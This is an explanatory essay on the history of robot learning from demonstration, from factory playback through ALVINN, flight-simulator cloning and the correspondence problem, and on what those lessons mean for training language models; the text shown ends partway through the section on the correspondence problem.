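# Learning from demonstration in robotics: its history and its legacy for AI alignment

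## What learning from demonstration is, and how it began in factories

Learning from demonstration means training a machine on examples of a teacher performing a task. It developed in robotics, where the usual alternative is to program every movement. Its other names include programming by demonstration and teaching by showing in older papers, and imitation learning in most later ones. Calinon's *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* lists robots that learned this way to pour drinks, cook rice, play the drums, return a table tennis ball and roll out pizza dough.

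Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly in the same way. Their developers first train them on a very large body of text, then on answers that people wrote as examples, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Training any machine on human behaviour raises several problems. The copy is never exact, and small deviations can grow. The teacher has a different body from the learner, or knows different things. Teachers also make mistakes. Roboticists met all of these problems decades before language models existed, and they worked out partial solutions. Which of those solutions reached language model developers, which did the developers have to rediscover, and which have they left unused?

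### A cup, an arm and some definitions

Take a robot arm that has to pick up a cup and set it on a saucer. The *state* is everything one needs to know to model the situation at a given moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the opening of the gripper, the positions of cup and saucer. An *action* is anything the robot can do to change the state, usually a command to its motors. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it observes. Schaal (1999), in *Is Imitation Learning the Route to Humanoid Robots?*, writes it as a function,

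$$u = \pi(x, \alpha, t),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $t$ the time and $\alpha$ a set of adjustable numbers (in a neural network, its weights). To learn a policy is to find good values for $\alpha$. A *demonstration* is a record of the teacher doing the task once, ideally a list of states with the action the teacher took in each. The number of steps in one attempt, written $T$, is the *horizon*.

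*Supervised learning* means learning to turn inputs into outputs from examples that include the right output. A demonstration that contains both states and actions is a set of such examples, so one can simply choose the $\alpha$ that makes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t - \pi(x_t, \alpha) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. This is *behavioural cloning*: predict what the teacher did in each recorded situation, and do that. The phrase came from machine learning. Klingspor, Demiris and Kaiser (1997), in *Human-Robot-Communication and Machine Learning*, noted that it had become popular there as a synonym for acquiring skills from human demonstrations. Their own field mostly said programming by demonstration.

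The last basic term is the *reward function*, a numerical score of states or behaviours that a learner tries to maximise. Engineers often turn the sign round and write a cost to minimise. Schaal, Ijspeert and Billard (2003), in *Computational Approaches to Motor Learning by Imitation*, happen to use a cup as well. If the task is to reach for it, the cost can be the squared distance between hand and cup. But suppose the teacher reached for it along a strangely curved path. If the curve matters, the cost needs a second term for departures from the teacher's movement. In symbols, with $h_t$ for the robot's hand at step $t$, $h^*_t$ for the teacher's and $c$ for the cup,

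$$J = \lVert h_T - c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h^*_t \rVert^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the manner of reaching matters relative to the result. A single recording isn't enough to determine it, because the teacher may have been avoiding a lamp or may just reach oddly.

Behavioural cloning avoids the question, because the learner copies the movement without any account of its purpose. This makes it simple, but Schaal and colleagues describe three limitations. The robot cannot improve by practice, since it has no measure of how well it is doing. It is not guaranteed to reach the cup from a starting position the teacher never used. And a policy learned for one target position issues the wrong commands when the target moves. The other broad strategy is to infer the teacher's goal from the demonstrations and then pursue it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement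 learning or, in control engineering, inverse optimal control.

Schaal uses Honda's humanoid robot of the 1990s to show why it is impractical for such a robot to learn without a teacher, by trial and error from a reward that people specify (*reinforcement learning*). The robot had 30 degrees of freedom, that is, 30 independent ways of moving. Even with only three commands for each (forward, backward, stay), it would have $3^{30}$, or more than $10^{14}$, possible actions in every state. No robot can try them all, so a demonstration helps by narrowing the search to a small part of that space.

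### Three ways to show a robot what to do

What gets recorded depends on how the teacher gives the demonstration. In *teleoperation*, the teacher steers the robot from a distance with a joystick, a screen or an exoskeleton worn on the arm. The robot performs the task with its own gripper and logs its own sensor readings, so the recorded states and actions are in a form it can use directly. Better devices also transmit forces back, so the teacher can partly feel what the gripper touches.

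In *kinesthetic teaching*, the teacher takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it to the cup while the motors cancel the arm's weight and the joint sensors record the movement. Here too, the teacher can demonstrate only movements that the robot's body can make. The drawback, Calinon points out, is that the teacher is no longer doing the task herself and can guide only a few joints at once. She can't demonstrate most fast movements this way.

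The teacher can also place the cup by hand while cameras or motion sensors record the movement. This *observational learning* is easiest for the teacher but hardest for the robot. Because a human hand differs from a gripper, someone must decide which robot movement corresponds to the human one (the *correspondence problem*). Half of the training example is also missing because, as Schaal and colleagues stress, an observer sees positions, velocities and accelerations but not the commands that produced them.

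An experiment in *Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1997) illustrates this loss. A person balanced a pole for 30 seconds in front of a robot's two cameras. The robot, a human-like arm, then learned to balance a pole in a single trial, compared with 10 to 20 without a demonstration. The footage reliably captured how a pole moves when the hand under it accelerates. The robot learned this and used it to compute its own policy, rather than copying the person's. A policy extracted from the footage could easily have dropped the pole, because the robot's vision lagged by about 120 milliseconds and people who balance poles rely partly on internal state that no camera records.

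### Record and playback

Factories programmed robots by demonstration long before anyone called it learning. Lozano-Perez (1983) surveyed the industrial robot programming of the time in *Robot Programming* and reported that the earliest and most widespread method was to move the robot by hand to each desired position and record its joint coordinates. The operator added signals such as "close the gripper" or "switch on the welding gun" at the right points. The resulting program was a list of joint positions and signals that the robot ran through. Most people called this teaching by showing, but Lozano-Perez preferred *guiding*.

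Guiding had two common versions. With a *teach pendant*, a hand-held control box, the operator stored a few positions and the robot interpolated between them. For spray painting, where the exact sweep of the gun matters, the operator moved the arm through the whole job while the robot stored closely spaced positions at fixed time intervals. Neither version needed a general-purpose computer, which is why guiding spread so early.

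In the notation above, pure playback is a policy that depends only on time, $u = \pi(t)$. If someone moves the cup five centimetres, the gripper misses it and the arm still goes through the motion of placing it on the saucer. Factories dealt with this by controlling the robot's surroundings. Feeders delivered every part to the same spot, and engineers designed special devices to absorb the remaining uncertainty. This worked for spot welding, painting and simple handling of materials. But each new job required a large investment in design and equipment, and Lozano-Perez concluded that much of the robots' potential versatility was wasted.

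Some manufacturers extended the method. Lozano-Perez describes a program for a robot, made by the Swedish company ASEA, that moves parts of different heights from a pallet to a drilling machine and then to a second pallet. The operator teaches one position above the tallest part, a second at the height of the shortest, and a third where the fingers should grip. In use, the robot starts at the top with its fingers closed and descends until it feels contact. It then opens its fingers, moves down from that point by the taught distance between the second and third positions, and closes them. Because this movement starts where the robot touches the part, the robot can handle parts whose heights nobody recorded. The program uses one binary signal as its memory, on for picking up and off for putting down.

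The trick works because a person foresaw one kind of variation and wrote it into the program. Most variation in real work is harder to plan for. A part may be missing, a pin may miss its hole, or something may slip out of the robot's fingers. Lozano-Perez observed that checks for such failures, and decisions about what to do next, made up most of the statements in many robot programs. A recording of one successful run contains no such checks or decisions. To add them, a factory needed a programmer who could write sensor tests and branches in a robot language, and Lozano-Perez noted that these languages were not accessible to the typical factory worker. Research in the next decade aimed to produce the branches without needing a programmer to write them.

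### From recordings to rules

The research systems of the 1980s took their method from the artificial intelligence of the time, which represented knowledge as symbols and rules. Later reviews, including *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008), name Dufay and Latombe (1984), Levas and Selfridge (1984) and Segre and DeJong (1985) as typical. They also list Lozano-Perez's survey, which mainly describes ways of programming robots and does not introduce a system that learns rules.

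In the procedure that Schaal and Billard and colleagues describe, an operator drives the arm through the task several times. The system stores positions and forces, along with the locations of the obstacles and the target. It then divides each recording into *subgoals*, such as "gripper around the cup" and "cup above the saucer", and joins them with simple actions, usually the straight point-to-point moves that industrial robots could already make. Each recording becomes a chain of states linked by actions.

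The recorded numbers differ from one demonstration to the next because people vary and sensors are noisy, so the system translates them into words. It describes states by relations such as "in contact" or "near to", and actions by names such as "move above" or "grasp object". If the cup is 41 millimetres from the saucer in one recording and 38 in another, both distances become "near to". Each demonstration is now a graph, with states as nodes and actions as arrows between them. The system can overlay several graphs, merge nodes that mean the same thing and delete unnecessary ones. This produces rules such as "if the gripper holds the cup and the cup is above the saucer, then move down until contact". Chained together, the rules form a controller that checks the current state before it acts.

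This is a real advance over playback because the action now depends on the state. If the cup starts somewhere else, "move above the cup" still makes sense. But the system learned less than it seems to have, because someone had to define the relations beforehand, including how many millimetres counts as "near", and supply a working controller for every action in the vocabulary. If a particular cup has to be tilted slightly as it comes down, and the vocabulary has no action for tilting, no number of demonstrations will teach the system to do it.

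According to Billard and colleagues, this first wave lost momentum in the late 1980s. They do not say why, but the dependence on hand-made vocabulary is a plausible cause, since their comparison of methods names it as the main drawback of the symbolic approach. Schaal adds that elementary actions such as "go forward" scale badly to robots with many joints. Work along these lines continued, though. *Programming Robots by Example* (1992) presents ETAR, a system whose user physically leads the robot through a task. From the sampled path, ETAR derives a general procedure that can contain loops, branches and variables. As late as 2003, Schaal and colleagues judged that many recent systems still followed essentially the old strategy, using cameras and sensor gloves instead of having a person guide the robot's arm by hand.

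### What, how, when and whom to imitate

In 1994 Münch, Kreuziger, Kaiser and Dillmann, also with industrial robots in mind, proposed using machine learning to recognise the elementary actions in a recording, which programmers had done by hand. Their more lasting contribution, which Billard and colleagues credit to them, was to ask how a robot can generalise a task and reproduce a skill in an entirely new situation, how to judge the quality of a reproduction, and what part the user should play in the learning.

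They acknowledged that a sequence of discrete actions is only part of a skill, because the motors also need continuous trajectories, and they proposed relying on the user to fill the gap. The robot could ask for more information when it met an ambiguity. The user would watch the robot try, then supply further demonstrations in regions that the earlier ones had not covered. The user therefore judged the reproduction as well as providing the data, and controlled how far the skill generalised. Two of the four continued in this direction with Friedrich, Münch and colleagues (1996), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration (RPD)*, whose subtitle refers to supporting the machine's inferences "by human interaction". This was an early form of finding where the learner actually goes wrong and teaching it there, an idea for which later researchers developed algorithms and proofs.

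Around 2000 the field condensed its concerns into four questions: what to imitate, how to imitate, when to imitate and whom to imitate.

The question of what to imitate is the problem of the curved path again. A single demonstration cannot settle it, but several can help. If the teacher's hand takes a different route to the saucer each time and the cup always lands upright in the middle, then the task is probably the landing, and the route is probably incidental. Many systems turn this into a *metric of imitation*, a cost function that gives each component of the movement a weight, with the most weight on components that stay the same across demonstrations. Calinon illustrates why the weights must differ by noting that dropping a bouillon cube into a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. The inference can fail. If a teacher always uses the same table, the robot may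 treat the table's height as essential.

The "how" question is which of its own movements the robot should use to get the same result with a different body or in a different setting. Breazeal and Scassellati's *Robots that imitate humans* treats "what" and "how" as the fundamental problems of robot imitation, and nearly all the work went into them. "When" and "whom" are the questions of whether the learner should copy at a given moment and which of the available teachers it should copy. Billard and colleagues reported in 2008 that researchers had left both largely unexplored. That is understandable in a laboratory, where the teacher is the graduate student holding the arm and the demonstration starts when she presses the button.

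### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the terms used in learning from demonstration apply to it almost unchanged.

| Term | Robot arm with a cup | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles, gripper, positions of cup and saucer | The text so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token |
| Policy | The controller that picks the command | The model, which gives each possible next token a probability |
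| Demonstration | A recorded placing of the cup | An example answer written by a person |
| Horizon | Steps until the cup stands on the saucer | Tokens until the answer ends |
| Behavioural cloning | Predicting the teacher's command in each state | Supervised fine-tuning |

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the further training of a language model on example answers. For every position in an answer, training raises the probability of the token the human writer put there, given everything before it. With $s_t$ for the text so far and $a_t$ for the writer's next token, it maximises

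$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is the same sum that the cup-placing robot minimises, except that the robot measures error differently. During training, the text so far is always written by a human, but in use it soon consists of the model's own words, just as the robot's arm is soon in a position that results from its own earlier movements.

A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements to predict how good a behaviour or a text is. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which comes after fine-tuning, trains a reward model and then trains a policy to score well on it.

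Learning from demonstration is in some respects easier for a language model than for a robot. The teacher's actions are fully visible because they are the tokens in the text, and the model produces its own text from the same set of tokens. But the knowledge the writer used to choose those tokens is as hidden as the pole-balancer's internal state. Whom to imitate, a question roboticists could leave alone, also becomes a practical question when a company hires many people to write and rate answers.

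A lesson counts here as *carried over* from robotics to language models if there is evidence that it passed between the fields, such as a citation, a researcher who worked in both, or a method that kept its name. It counts as *rediscovered* if people who work on language models reached the same finding later and their papers show no sign of the robotics work. It counts as *neglected* if roboticists had established a problem or a remedy, the same conditions hold for language models, and common practice there doesn't account for it. The first two can be hard to tell apart, because researchers pick up ideas from courses and conversations that they never cite.

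## Machines that copied drivers and pilots, 1988 to 1999

The rule-learning systems of the 1980s needed a person to list the relevant features of a task beforehand, whereas a neural network can find useful features in raw sensor data. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a van. ALVINN became the standard early example of behavioural cloning.

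### A van that learned from its driver

ALVINN controlled only the steering of the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van with a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers on board.

The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from artificial pictures of roads instead of from a human driver. A program drew 1,200 of these pictures and labelled each with the correct steering direction. Once that program was written, training a usable road follower took half an hour, whereas Carnegie Mellon's vision groups had spent many months hand-tuning programs that performed about as well. The network drove the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, and later at 1.8 metres per second.

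The artificial road images took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends handled sharp ones poorly. Roads with several lanes would have needed a far more elaborate generator. Pomerleau therefore switched to training on real images and a human driver's steering.

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from about two years later, describes a small network. Software shrinks the camera image to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels, and all 960 brightness values feed into five hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sends a signal based on that sum to all 30 output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network has 4,950 adjustable connections in total.

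The training target is a smooth hill of activation across the output units, centred on the direction the driver chose. Pomerleau gives the formula in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991):

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of unit $i$ from the correct direction, counted in units. The van steers towards the centre of the hill that the network produces, which can lie between two units. The hill also makes learning easier, because two slightly different road images now call for slightly different outputs. If only one unit were allowed to be active, a tiny shift in the image could require a completely different answer.

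A person drove the Navlab at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the ALVINN network trained on the camera images and the driver's steering. The network could then follow the road on its own, including stretches it had not been trained on. It processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. ALVINN added flexibility rather than speed, since Ernst Dickmanns's hand-programmed system was already driving at 60 miles per hour on the German autobahn by tracking features such as painted lines.

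### What a good driver never shows

Training the network only on recordings of a competent driver would not have worked. Such a driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back from it. The network will sometimes stray, and it then receives an image unlike any in its training data when the right response matters most. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that a network must also be shown how to recover from mistakes. About two decades later, researchers proved how such errors compound over the course of a task.

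Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, judged it impractical to have the driver swerve on purpose so that the network could learn to recover. Someone would have to switch the learning off each time the driver headed for the edge of the road and on again for the return, or the network would learn to swerve as well. The driver would also have to repeat this many times in many conditions, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

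Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software instead. For every camera image, the software computed 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course. Pomerleau knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could use perspective geometry to calculate where each patch of road would appear.

Each altered image also needed an altered steering direction. The software assumed that the driver was aiming for a point a fixed distance ahead, and computed the steering that would bring the displaced van to that same point. The geometry is simple. If the point lies $L$ metres ahead and $s$ metres to the side, the van reaches it along a circle of curvature

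$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{L^2 + s^2}.$$

Suppose the driver is heading straight for a point 7 metres ahead. In the copy where the van is one metre too far left, the correct answer is a right turn with a radius of 25 metres, and the network can learn that turn without anyone having driven it.

Training on hundreds of nearly identical images from a long straight stretch would also make the network lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 examples. In each cycle, a new image and its 14 copies replaced 15 old examples, and the network trained once on all 200. About 50 cycles were enough to train the network.

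In the 1991 version, 10 of the 15 discarded examples were those the network already reproduced best, which kept the buffer from filling with examples of straight road. The software picked the other five at random because drivers occasionally steer wrongly for a moment. A network cannot fit such mistakes well, so discarding only well-learned examples would have kept them in the buffer indefinitely.

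The method gave the network recovery examples with almost no extra effort, but an engineer had to specify how the image changes when the van moves and what the right response then is. Both are easy to work out for a van on flat ground but hard for a gripper that has half dropped a cup. Transforming an image geometrically also can't add a car that wasn't in it. In a typical four-minute training run, the network saw few or no passing cars, and it could drive erratically when one appeared. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, dealt with this by modelling what such rare scenes look like and adding them to the training images. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

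### The ditch and the brake light

One of ALVINN's failures had a different cause. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it was trained on, but swerved from one side of the road to the other when he tested it going the opposite way. He inspected the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had been steering mostly by the ditch, which was on the left when it drove the opposite way.

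On the training drive, the ditch reliably indicated the correct direction, and nothing in the data showed that it was incidental. Pomerleau concluded that his networks tended to use any image feature that consistently correlated with correct steering, and he advised training them on a wide variety of situations.

Pomerleau had guarded against a similar fault in 1988. The first ALVINN received an extra input indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and it had to make the same comparison for the current image. Since the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have copied the input to the output and ignored the camera. To prevent this, Pomerleau set the extra input to random values early in training, until the network had learned to use the camera image.

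De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the general problem much later, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a network trained to copy a driver can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Light and braking go together almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road ahead, and drives better.

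*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the teacher's action for its cause. Sequential tasks are especially prone to it because current observations contain traces of the teacher's recent actions.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the teacher's previous action to the observations in several standard control problems and Atari games. In the games, they showed this action as a small symbol on the screen. With the extra information, the clones needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the extra symbol predicted unseen demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

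They found the same pattern in driving experiments that Dequan Wang and colleagues had run in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with one network that saw the car's recent path and one that did not.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

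People who build supervised learning systems usually judge them by their error on examples held back from training, but here the system with the lower error is the worse driver.

De Haan and colleagues proposed solving this problem by experiment. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that it contained one policy for each guess about which inputs matter. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ such guesses, more than a billion for the 30 numbers that described a Pong screen. To keep the search manageable, they assumed that each input contributes separately to how well a guess performs. They let the network play with different inputs hidden and estimated those contributions from the scores. On two of the control problems, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert about situations where the policies disagreed also worked on those two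 problems, but not on the Atari games. In all these tests the researchers planted the misleading input themselves, and they left realistic settings to future work.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis and traces the classic failures to feedback. The learner's actions alter its later inputs, so it faces a different distribution of situations from the teacher's. The two accounts overlap in the brake-light case, where the light misleads the network only because the network now controls the brake. The causal account, in which the network has learned the wrong cause, suggests finding the right inputs, while the feedback account suggests correcting for the shift in distribution. The ditch fits the causal account better, since it changed sides because Pomerleau turned the van round, not because of the network's own steering.

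Later work has mostly treated particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that repeat their previous action. Its method needs no trial runs because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the source of the problem. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that may learn to locate a bowl instead of the cup if the bowl always stands next to the cup during training. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the same confusion affects rewards learned from people's preferences.

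A recent case concerns correcting a large robot model after installation. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a small added network learns the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the model's intended action $a_b$. It seems natural to show the small network $a_b$, since that is what it has to correct. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, prove that this defeats the purpose. If $\Delta$ is the small network's output, its error is

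$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h .$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that copies the operator's whole action. A network that sees $a_b$ can cancel it exactly, so it has to learn the complete task from a few corrections, without using the large model's skill. The proof assumes a network that can represent any function of its inputs. No small network can do that, but the proof shows the direction in which training pushes one. Guo and colleagues withhold $a_b$ from the network. With two hours of human data, their method raised a robot's success at a socket-insertion task from 10.0% to 53.3%. They still call the wider family of faults "a standing hazard" of imitation learning, because no fix for one instance has been shown to work for another.

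### Learning to fly

While Pomerleau was training networks on the road, Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and colleagues were copying pilots in a flight simulator. For *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst et al., 1992), three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. The plan had seven stages, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator logged the aircraft's state and the pilot's control movements.

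The learner was a program that builds *decision trees*, which are nested tests such as "is the altitude above this value?" that end in an action. It built a separate tree for each of four controls (elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps) at each stage, 28 in all. The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because people fly in different styles, and a mixture of styles might not work. They then converted the trees into autopilot code and ran it in the simulator. The resulting autopilots could fly the whole flight plan, including the landing.

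The decision trees also flew the aircraft more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from, which researchers called the clean-up effect. A pilot hesitates and overcorrects, and these errors vary from one flight to the next even when the aircraft is in the same state. A tree that keeps only what is consistent across many flights leaves most of them out. A copy can therefore be better than its teacher where the teacher's faults are random, but the program cannot distinguish a habit that the pilot repeats on every flight from part of the skill.

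Averaging does not help in situations that no pilot flew through, and a modest change in conditions could make the clones fail. They were also tied to one flight plan. The tree for the second turn contained thresholds that suited that turn but did not represent the heading the pilot was trying to reach, so a different route required new flights and new trees.

In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut built a system that learned separately which goals the pilot set and how to control the aircraft to achieve a given goal. They could then reuse the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. They also improved performance by allowing for reaction time. A pilot responds to what the instruments showed a moment earlier, so a system trained on logs that pair each movement with the current reading learns the wrong response.

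### Swinging up a pendulum

Roboticists had already separated the goal from the movement in an experiment with a human-like robot arm. In Atkeson and Schaal's *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a person held a pendulum by its hinge and moved their hand from side to side to swing it from hanging down to standing upright. The robot watched and then had to do the same.

Its first approach was to replay the hand movement, and the pendulum did not come up. The physics makes this unsurprising. Let $\theta$ be the pendulum's angle from upright, $l$ its length, $g$ gravity and $a$ the sideways acceleration of the hand. Ignoring friction,

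$$l\,\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta,$$

and the energy of the swing, per unit of mass, changes at the rate

$$\dot E = -\,a\,l\,\dot\theta\cos\theta .$$

A push can add energy to the pendulum or remove it, depending on where the pendulum is and which way it is moving. The person watched the pendulum and timed each push accordingly, but the recording preserves the pushes without the rule for timing them. A robot arm never follows a recorded path perfectly, and its grip and friction differ from a hand's. Once the robot's pendulum lags a little behind the person's, pushes copied exactly can start to slow it down.

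Atkeson and Schaal instead used the demonstration to build a reward function, which scored an attempt by how closely the pendulum and the hand followed the demonstrated motion. The robot also used its own attempts to learn a model that predicted how the pendulum would respond to a given hand movement. A planner then searched for the hand movement that would score best according to the model. After each attempt, the robot updated the model and planned again. It succeeded after very few trials, using a hand movement that differed from the person's.

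An equation with a few unknown constants and a more flexible predictor with no fixed equation both worked as models, but neither was perfect. If an equation leaves out a real effect, more data will not fix it, and the plan keeps missing in the same way. The researchers therefore added a component that adjusted the task based on the result, without using the model. If the pendulum keeps falling short, for instance, the robot can plan for a larger swing than it needs.

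The researchers had already decided to judge the robot by how closely it matched the demonstration, which only filled in the details. The robot therefore inferred less here than the phrase "learning a reward function" may suggest. Methods for the harder problem of inferring what a teacher values from their behaviour came later.

### What practitioners believed by 1999

In a companion study, Schaal (1997) compared several kinds of reinforcement learning with and without a demonstration. Every method benefited when the system responded roughly in proportion to its commands, as a nearly upright pole does. For general nonlinear problems such as the swing-up, methods that learned a model of the task became much faster, while those that learned only the value of each state or action improved little. A demonstration covers a narrow range of situations, but a model learned from it can still predict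 what happens somewhat outside that range.

Schaal's 1999 review of imitation in humanoid robots reflects this experience in saying that a demonstration narrows the search and the robot learns the rest through practice. Schaal also expected robots to build skills from *movement primitives*, which are whole movements, such as a reach or a swing, that can be adjusted by changing a few numbers. Neuroscientists had recently found areas of the primate brain that are active both when an animal performs a movement and when it sees one, and Schaal took this as a possible basis for imitation in nature. On this view, a robot would recognise what a teacher was doing by matching it to movements it could make itself. This assumes that the robot's body can make comparable movements.

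## Different bodies and imperfect teachers, 1994 to 2012

Few robots have bodies that can make the same movements as their teachers. From 1998, Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn at the University of Hertfordshire studied what counts as a correct copy when the learner's body differs from the teacher's. Every method of imitation needs some answer to this question.

### What counts as the same behaviour

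Even between two people, there is more than one way to copy a movement. If a woman raises her left arm, someone facing her can copy her by raising the left arm or, like a mirror, the right. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* also describes dolphins that imitated people, wiggling their pectoral fins when a person waved her forearms and raising their tails when she raised her legs.

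Nehaniv and Dautenhahn state the correspondence problem roughly as follows. The teacher's behaviour passes through a series of subgoals, and the learner has to find and carry out actions, with its own body, that pass through corresponding subgoals. Most of the difficulty lies in the word "corresponding", for which they give a formal condition. Let $x$ be a state of the learner and $y$ a state of the teacher, and let $a$ and $b$ be sequences of their actions (sequences, because one movement by the teacher may take the learner several). A correspondence is a set $\Phi$ of matching states and a set $\Psi$ of matching action sequences such that

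$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (a,b)\in\Psi \quad\Rightarrow\quad (xa,\,yb)\in\Phi ,$$

where $xa$ is the state the learner reaches by performing $a$ from $x$. In words, matching actions that start from matching states must lead to matching states. If "cup in gripper" matches "cup in hand", and the robot's way of lowering the cup matches the person's, then both have to end with the cup on the saucer.

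Many correspondences satisfy this condition, so the learner also needs a score. It divides the teacher's behaviour into $k$ pieces and chooses its own actions to keep the total mismatch small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,b_i),(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

The function $d$ determines whether the actions, the states or both have to match. The number $k$ is the *granularity*, or fineness, of the imitation. With $k=1$, only the end result counts. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn regard the choice as partly subjective because it depends on who is judging. For example, a bird that had learned to imitate an ultrasonic dog whistle would seem silent to a person without special equipment.

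### A bishop copies a queen

To see how much these choices matter, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, had chess pieces imitate one another rather than play a game. Each piece had a "body" that could make only certain moves, and it tried to repeat another piece's movement across the board.

Suppose a queen starts on a1, moves up to a4 and then across to d4. A bishop and a knight, also starting on a1, each have to copy it. The three levels of granularity the researchers used give very different results for this sequence of moves.

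| What has to match | Squares to reach | Bishop | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | d4 | Exact, in one move | Exact, in two moves |
| Trajectory (where each move ends) | a4, d4 | Can never reach a4 | Exact, in six moves |
| Path (every square crossed) | a2, a3, a4, b4, c4, d4 | Can reach only a3, b4 and d4 | Exact, in 18 moves |

The bishop stays on squares of one colour, so it imitates perfectly by the first standard but poorly by the other two. The knight can meet all three standards, but at the finest level most of its 18 moves take it to other parts of the board.

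The pieces built up a library of matches. A simple search proposed moves that brought the piece closer to its target, so it never found the detours a knight often needs to reach a nearby square, which begin by moving away from it. A second routine therefore searched the piece's own past moves for combinations that produced the right displacement.

The same researchers simulated robot arms that drew a line with their tips. An imitating arm could match the teacher's actions (changes in its joint angles), its states (the arm's posture) or its effects (the line). In one test, the imitator's middle segment shrank from 20 units to 10 over ten attempts. An arm that matched actions drew a smaller version of the teacher's pattern, while an arm that matched postures adjusted its movements to preserve the pattern's shape. When all the segments shrank, matching the line worked very poorly because short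 arms could not make the long strokes.

A household robot's owner will mostly care about effects, such as where the cup ends up. But this still leaves several possible answers, as Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, demonstrated. A person moved three blocks around a surface half a metre square, and simulated robots had to do the same from a different starting arrangement. If the person moves an object from $p$ to $p'$, and the robot's object starts at $q$, the robot can aim for

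- the same displacement, $q' = q + (p' - p)$;
- the same place on the table, $q' = p'$;
- the same position relative to the other objects.

Suppose the person moves a cup from the 10-centimetre mark to a saucer at the 30-centimetre mark. On the robot's table, the cup starts at 20 and the saucer is at 45. Following the three rules, the robot would put the cup at 40, 30 and 45 respectively. Only the third rule gets the cup onto the saucer, but the second would be right if the person was just clearing a space.

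When the robot's table starts out exactly like the person's, all three rules give the same answer, so repeating a demonstration in an unchanged setting cannot show which rule the teacher meant. The researchers chose the rule for each block in advance rather than having the system infer it.

They also had to choose how one body maps onto another. In Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation* (2007), a posture is a list $S$ of joint angles and the mapping is a matrix of weights $C$:

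$$S^{\text{target}} = S^{\text{teacher}}\, C .$$

One matrix mapped a simulated person's arms and legs to the four legs of Sony's robot dog AIBO. Another mapped the person's left arm to the dog's tail and the right arm to its neck and head. Both mappings are valid, and which is useful depends on the task.

### Two mappings between teacher and robot

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, divided the correspondence problem into two steps. The *record mapping* runs from what the teacher experienced and did to what the data contain. The *embodiment mapping* runs from the data to what the robot can observe and do. With $z$ for an observation and $a$ for an action,

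$$(z,a)_{\text{teacher}} \;\xrightarrow{\;g_R\;}\; (z,a)_{\text{data}} \;\xrightarrow{\;g_E\;}\; (z,a)_{\text{robot}} .$$

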